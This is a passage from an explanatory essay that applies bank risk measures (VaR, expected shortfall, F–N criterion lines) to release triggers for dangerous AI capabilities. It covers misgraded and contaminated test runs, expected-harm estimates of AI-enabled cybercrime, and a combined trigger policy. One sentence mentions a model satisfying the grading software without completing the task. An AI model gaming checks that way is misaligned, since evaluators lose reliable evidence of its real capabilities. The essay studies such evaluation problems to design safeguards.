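On a scale with no maximum, one grading error can raise ES to any value, while VaR moves by two points. If the scale stops at 100, no single error could bring A's ES to the threshold of 65.

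Kou, Peng and Heyde argued in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords* (2013) that robustness is especially important in a risk measure that regulators impose. Two banks with the same portfolio should have to hold similar amounts of capital, even if they use slightly different models or data. They recommended the median of the tail instead of its mean. Similarly, two teams testing the same AI model should not reach opposite decisions because one of them made a single mistake.

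The Basel Committee nevertheless listed lower sensitivity to extreme outliers as a frequent advantage of ES. The two views are partly compatible because the committee was comparing 97.5% ES with 99% VaR. The 99% VaR is the third-largest of 250 daily losses. If that loss rises slightly, VaR rises by the same amount, but ES rises by only 16% of that amount because it averages the worst 6.25 days. ES is therefore steadier when the data contain many small errors, but a large error in the biggest loss can move ES without limit while leaving VaR unchanged.

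VaR loses this robustness when the scores have a gap like B's. If a grader wrongly records 100 for one of B's runs that should have scored 10, VaR jumps from 40 to 60 and the quantile trigger fires, while ES rises only from 80 to 88. Cont and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because it requires the distribution to have a single quantile at the chosen level, and B's does not.

### Misgraded, contaminated and cheated runs

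A capability evaluation can produce a false high score in several ways. A grader may credit an attack that didn't work, or the test system may lack a protection that the real one has. The model may have seen the solution in its training data, or may have satisfied the grading software without completing the task. The last two cases are hard to classify because a model that passes in either way has shown some ability, though perhaps not the one the testers meant to measure.

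These faults often affect several runs at once. If the solution to one task has leaked, all five attempts at it may succeed. Suppose this happens to A, and five runs that should have scored 10 score 100. ES rises to 100 and VaR rises from 40 to 50, so both triggers fire. Once six of a hundred runs are wrong, VaR can take whatever value those runs have. The quantile therefore protects much less well against errors that all come from the same task than against isolated errors.

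Statisticians often deal with outliers by trimming, which means discarding a fixed share of the most extreme results. If a developer discarded the highest of D's hundred scores, ES would fall from 54 to 42. This would be right if the score of 100 was a mistake, but if it was a real success, the developer would have discarded the most important result of the evaluation. The quantile has the same advantage and the same drawback, since D's VaR would still be 40 if that run had scored 10 instead of 100.

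In release decisions, verifying extreme results is better than trimming them. A developer usually has only a few alarming runs and a complete record of each, whereas a bank may have thousands of prices to clean. Testers can replay the recorded attack on a fresh copy of the target, confirm that the protections were in place, search the training data for the solution, and have a second person grade the result.

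Replaying an attack is different from asking the model to try again. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs will fail all of 20 further attempts 82% of the time. A developer that dismissed the original success because the model didn't repeat it would usually be wrong.

The Basel backtesting rules similarly require banks to document and explain every exception. A bank may disregard an exception if it shows that the cause was a risk factor with too little data to model, and that it holds enough separate capital for that factor to cover the loss. It must also notify the supervisor, who can object. A developer could likewise count a severe result until the testers identify a specific fault and someone outside the development team accepts their explanation. False alarms would then be more likely to delay a release, but only for as long as the check takes.

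Verification has to cover low scores too. If a grader overlooks a successful attack, or a software failure ends a run just before it would have succeeded, the low score gives nobody a reason to investigate. Testers can find some of these errors by checking a random sample of low-scoring runs.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank records a profit or loss every trading day, so within a year its supervisor can see whether the bank's risk model is badly wrong. An AI developer can run as many tests as it can afford, but test results are not real-world losses. There is no daily record of catastrophic AI misuse, and no society could tolerate enough cases to build one. Backtesting can therefore show whether a developer correctly predicted later test results, but not whether those results predict harm.

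Bank regulation has a closer parallel in default risk, the risk that a company or government fails to pay what it owes. The Basel Committee still requires VaR for this risk, at a 99.9% confidence level over one year. If the model is correct, losses should exceed the forecast about once in a thousand years. The committee accepts that ordinary backtesting cannot directly validate such a model, so banks have to rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios, which must include events that have never happened.

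When a bank has too few prices to model a risk factor, it must base its capital for that factor on a stress scenario. If it can't offer one that the supervisor accepts, it has to assume the maximum possible loss. A similar rule for AI would treat a dangerous capability as present when the tests are too few or too weak to judge it. This would burden developers, but it would remove the advantage they can gain from testing less.

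The two fields also use the result differently. VaR and ES give a bank an amount of money that it can hold as capital. If the estimate is slightly too low, the bank holds slightly too little, and the multiplier of at least 1.5 leaves a margin for error. A release trigger gives a yes or no, so the same small error either changes nothing or reverses the decision. Regulators can also adjust capital in small steps. The Federal Reserve proposes to set the extra requirement for the largest banks in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so that a small change in risk no longer causes a large jump. Developers could similarly adjust safeguards that come in degrees, such as monitoring or limits on who may use a model.

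Capital works because money can cover a trading loss. A developer could hold a reserve or buy insurance against some harms, such as theft by an attacker who used the model to help break into a company's network. But no reserve can reverse an epidemic, so safeguards against harms of that kind have to make them less likely or less severe before they happen.

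## Expected harm, frequency–severity curves and combined triggers

Besides using a single quantile or tail average, a developer can change how much the worst results count, estimate the harm a model would cause in the world, limit how often harm occurs at each level of severity, or apply several limits together.

### From the mean to the maximum

The tail average (ES) rises from the ordinary mean to the highest score as the confidence level α goes from 0 towards 1. At α = 0 it averages the whole distribution, and at α = 0.99, with a hundred runs, it includes only the highest-scoring run.

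| Invented model | α = 0 (mean) | α = 0.90 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.98 | α = 0.99 (highest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 50 |
| B | 15.0 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| C | 13.6 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 13.7 | 47 | 54 | 72 | 100 |

With the line at 65, the trigger fires for no model at α = 0.90, for B at α = 0.95, and for B and D at α = 0.98. D's one run at 100 has a weight of 1% in the mean, but 20% in the tail average at α = 0.95 and 50% at α = 0.98. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much a rare result should count, which is a judgement about harm rather than statistics.

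ES gives every run in the tail the same weight and every other run none. Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, let the weight rise gradually:

M(L) = ∫ φ(u) × VaR_u(L) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weight φ(u) is never negative, never falls as u rises, and integrates to 1. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. A weight of zero below α and 1/(1 − α) above it gives ES. VaR is not a spectral measure, because it puts all the weight on one percentile and none on anything worse. Every spectral measure, including ES, is coherent.

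For example, a developer could average expected shortfall at 0.95 with the highest score. The worst of a hundred runs then has a weight of 60%, and each of the next four has 10%. The combined score is 48 for A, 90 for B, 50 for C and 77 for D, so a trigger set at 65 fires for B and D.

However, no choice of weights makes the trigger fire for C but not for D. A spectral measure must give the worst run at least as much weight as any other, and D's worst run scores 50 points higher than C's, while C scores higher at five other ranks by a total of only 40 points. A developer that wants to act on C's frequent, moderately dangerous results without lowering the threshold for D needs a second kind of rule.

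### Thresholds for expected harm

A threshold could reasonably be set on the mean harm that a model would cause in the world, even though the mean of a set of test scores is a weak measure of danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold can be a single expected value, such as expected deaths per year, or several pairs of likelihood and severity.

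"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, especially for rare and severe events. The paper therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter. Until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

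Expected harm has one clear advantage over both tail measures: the expected harms of separate domains sum to the expected harm of the total. In the earlier example of two domains with a 4% chance of catastrophe each, the ES of the total ranged from 100 to 160, depending on whether the catastrophes coincided, but the mean of the total is 8 in every case. Padding with harmless routes also doesn't lower a sum of expected harms, because each such route adds zero.

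In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Experts estimate these figures first for a world with little or no AI, and then for models that can solve increasingly hard benchmark tasks. A simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them.

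A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method to cyberattacks, consulted a panel of human experts on one scenario and experimented with language models as estimators to cover more scenarios.

The method is meant to support claims such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", which look like limits on exceedance probability. But the simulation includes only the experts' uncertainty about the averages, not the variation in harm from year to year. Suppose the experts are certain that each year has a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss and otherwise no loss. They are then also certain that the average annual loss is $1 billion, so the simulation returns $1 billion every time and shows no chance of a larger loss.

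Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates risk when the distribution has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. Perrier suggests doing this by starting from the loss distribution of a comparable system without AI and mixing in a heavy-tailed one with a small probability ε. Experts would have to choose ε and the shape of the tail until real data arrived, and ES would depend heavily on their choices.

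Multiplying averages can also get the mean wrong. If a year is equally likely to bring 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate or 3,000 with a 3% rate, the expected number of successes is 50, but multiplying the averages gives 2,000 × 2% = 40. More attackers may well try when success is more likely, and Murray and colleagues leave this link out of their calculations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Checking it is laborious, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to check.

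### Expected harm from a frontier model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use expected harm to compare developers' thresholds for misuse. For each route to harm, they calculate:

expected annual harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The extra harm from AI is then added up over all the routes.

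They divide cybercrime into ten routes and consider a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. The success rate of 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten trials. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. The total for all ten routes depends on who can use the model:

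| How the developer releases the model | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download and modify | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues say that their inputs are their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method, and that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation. The figures for vetted access depend on guesses about how well vetting keeps criminals out. The researchers adjusted the baseline figures for the ten routes to add up to $500 billion, so these are not independent estimates. The $500 billion total is an outside estimate of annual cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from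 $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The extra harm from public access exceeds a limit of $1 billion a year even with the lowest baseline, but a limit this low hardly distinguishes between models. That harm is $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack twice in ten trials, and still $49.9 billion for a model that adds nothing on the attack routes against large companies. About 73% of the Mythos Preview total comes from phishing, common malware, business fraud and ransomware against small firms.

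The proposed cyber trigger doesn't use the dollar figures. At its lowest level, it requires safeguards once a model's success rate on the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. To prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval must be above zero. But a single success is enough to meet that condition, so the rule is still a maximum trigger. With one success in ten trials, for example, the 95% interval starts at 0.25%.

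Anterola and colleagues set no number for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no data for estimating N, P or h, or for checking a model's predictions. No single existing test covers every stage of an attack, leaves room for better models to score higher, and is trusted across the field. Expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage would fill part of the gap, but they don't exist yet in a form that several companies could share.

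They do specify what a future biological trigger should look like. It would fire if AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The increase would also have to come from the physical and hands-on stages that now hold attackers back. This is a quantile rule, so although the proposal starts from expected harm, its trigger doesn't depend on how large the increase is in the worst tenth of scenarios.

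### How a mean can hide a catastrophe

The rarest of the ten cyber routes is an attack that compromises systems on a national scale. The assumptions are 12 attempts a year without AI, 2% more with it, a 0.1% success rate for the extra attempts and $10 billion of harm per success. On these assumptions, AI would cause one extra success about every 4,200 years. This adds $2.4 million a year to expected harm, which rounds to $0.00 billion in the results.

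Now suppose such an attack would do $10 trillion of harm, a thousand times as much. The total for public access would rise by less than 4%, from $67.9 billion to $70.3 billion. Raising the assumed success rate of phishing from 12% to 13.5% would have the same effect, so the total alone doesn't show whether the increase comes from more ordinary fraud or a possible economic collapse.

Unlike the quantile, the mean counts the catastrophe in proportion to its severity and probability. But common harms can make up so much of the total that errors in estimating them are larger than the catastrophe's contribution. A developer can reduce this problem by reporting each route to harm separately, or by setting a separate limit on very severe events.

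### Limits at every severity

Safety regulators in several industries set such limits with an F–N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill n or more people, for every n. A criterion line gives the highest frequency that the regulator will accept:

F(n) ≤ C / nᵃ for every n

C is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and a controls how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that with a = 1, frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on the line. With a = 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer.

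Regulators often use two lines. *Characteristics, Cause, and Severity Analysis for Hazmat Transportation Risk Management* sets a = 1 for both, with C = 0.1 for the upper line and 0.001 for the lower. Accidents with 1,000 or more deaths are then unacceptable if they happen more than once in 10,000 years, and broadly acceptable if they happen less than once in a million years. Between the lines, the operator has to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Italy's road-tunnel rules, the subject of *Assessing Risk Acceptability and Tolerability in Italian Tunnels with the Quantum Gu@larp*, also have separate limits for tolerable and acceptable risk.

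F(n) is an exceedance frequency, so each point on the line works like a quantile trigger, and the whole line applies many of them at once. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks risk analyses on five levels. The lowest identifies only the worst case, and the highest presents a family of risk curves that also show how confident the analysts are. A developer could apply the same idea to test runs, with three limits in place of a continuous line:

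| Severity score | Permitted share of runs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 5% | 3% | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| 65 or more | 2% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| 90 or more | 0.5% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

C breaks the first limit, B breaks the second and third, and D breaks the third. Only A stays within all three. The limits correspond to quantile triggers at α = 0.95, 0.98 and 0.995, and, like any quantile rule, they need only a ranking of outcomes. The third limit is hard to verify because a developer would need 598 independent runs, all below 90, to show at 95% confidence that the true share is under 0.5%.

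The choice of line is also hard to defend. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

### The objection to criterion lines

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that criterion FN‐lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents.

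For example, suppose the limit is F(n) ≤ 0.1/n. Plant X can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and occurs 0.0011 times a year. The limit for 100 deaths is 0.001, so X fails. Plant Y is exactly on the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000, so it passes. Adding up F(n) over every n gives the expected number of deaths a year, which is 0.11 for X and about 0.75 for Y, so the plant that passes has almost seven times as many expected deaths as the one that fails.

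In the second case, one site has accidents that kill ten people at a rate of 0.009 a year, which is 90% of the limit. Another has accidents that kill 1,000 people at a rate of 0.00008 a year, which is 80% of the limit, so the second site looks slightly safer. Both then add the same new hazard, which kills 1,000 people at a rate of 0.00005 a year. The first site still passes, but the second reaches 130% of the limit and fails, so the same change has reversed their order. The second site has fewer expected deaths both before and after the change.

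One reply is that expected disutility also depends on a contestable judgment about whether one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each, or just as bad. This is much the same decision as choosing the slope of the line. Expected disutility would also require good estimates of frequency at every severity, and because these are combined in a single total, an error about common accidents can outweigh everything known about rare ones.

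The objection applies strongly when a line is used to rank plants or AI models, or to reject one that crosses it slightly at a single point. It is much weaker when crossing the line only triggers a closer review, because the reviewer can then see that X is safer than Y.

### Severity lines in the law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a single severity threshold. As Anterola and colleagues summarise the two laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An event that kills 51 people and one that kills five million both exceed the threshold, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't include a numerical threshold for how probable such an event must be.

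SB 53 applies its $1 billion threshold to a single incident, whereas the expected-harm model adds up the harm from all incidents in a year. Only two of the ten cyber routes have an average harm above $1 billion per success, and AI adds about 0.0026 successes a year across those two routes, or one in 380 years. If every success did exactly the average harm for its route, public access to the model would cause $67.9 billion of expected harm a year but have only about a 0.26% annual chance of causing an incident over the threshold. Anterola and colleagues recognise this mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a reference point.

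In biology, the legal threshold for a catastrophe is far below the most severe cases that developers have in mind, such as the new weapons that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers. A trigger designed for those cases could stay off for a model that might help someone kill several hundred people, even though the law treats such an event as catastrophic.

SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leave the choice of statistic to developers. SB 53 requires them to assess catastrophic risks and publish their safety measures, but it penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, not for breaching a limit shared by all companies. The Code calls on its signatories to estimate risks and, under Measure 3.3, to carry out "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define this term and that experts disagree about what it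 means, so the measure doesn't commit developers to a quantile, a tail average or expected harm.

### A combined trigger

Since each rule misses something that another catches, a developer could use three together:

- It adds safeguards if VaR at 0.95 reaches 45.
- It adds safeguards if ES at 0.95 reaches 65.
- It holds the release for a review if any single verified outcome reaches 90.

| Invented model | VaR | ES | Highest score | Result |
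|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 50 | no action |
| B | 40 | 80 | 100 | safeguards and review |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | safeguards |
| D | 40 | 54 | 100 | review |

The third rule leads to a review because one result, even a verified one, doesn't show how often the model can repeat it or what an attacker could do with it. The reviewers could still decide that D needs the same safeguards as B.

Without the tail-average rule, B would still go to review, but the reviewers would decide what to do about it. With the rule, that decision doesn't depend on their judgment. The rule also catches some models that the other two miss. If a model's five worst runs all scored 80 and the rest scored 40 or less, only the tail average would reach its threshold.

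The combination also makes padding harder, since harmless results can't remove B's run at 100. The policy would still need to set a minimum number of runs, so that a developer can't avoid a review by testing less.

Some models still set off none of the three triggers. If five runs scored 64 and the rest 40 or less, VaR would be 40, and ES and the highest score would both be 64, so no trigger would be set off. To narrow the range of results that the triggers miss, the developer would have to add more triggers.

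More rules also mean more false alarms. If each of the three rules had a 5% chance of firing when it shouldn't, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 15%, depending on how often the rules misfire together. In the earlier calculation, the quantile rule alone gave a false alarm in 21% of tests for a model that reaches the line in 4% of runs.

False alarms under the third rule become more common as testing increases. Suppose graders wrongly record an extreme score in one run in a thousand. The chance of at least one such error is then about 10% in 100 runs and 63% in 1,000. Verification should catch most of these errors before they hold up a release, but testers have to spend time on each one.

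Deciding how many false alarms to accept is partly a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between missed dangers and false alarms as one of three trade-offs in setting a threshold. The other two are how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should matter.

The combined trigger also depends on four numbers that don't come from any theory: 0.95, 45, 65 and 90. For the four invented models, the table's results would stay the same with the tail-average line anywhere above 54 and up to 80, and the review line anywhere above 50 and up to 100. The quantile line can move less, since a line at 40 would catch every model and one at 51 would miss C. These ranges are weak evidence about real models, because the four were invented to make the rules disagree.

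In principle, a developer could derive the numbers by deciding how much harm is acceptable and using a risk model to work backwards to the test results that would imply that much harm. Koessler and colleagues want companies to set capability thresholds this way. The cyber estimates are still too rough for that, and there are none for biology, so for now the numbers would rest mostly on expert judgement. A developer can at least publish them before it tests a model, which would prevent it from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold also gives companies a stronger reason to produce low estimates, so someone outside the company would need to check the results.
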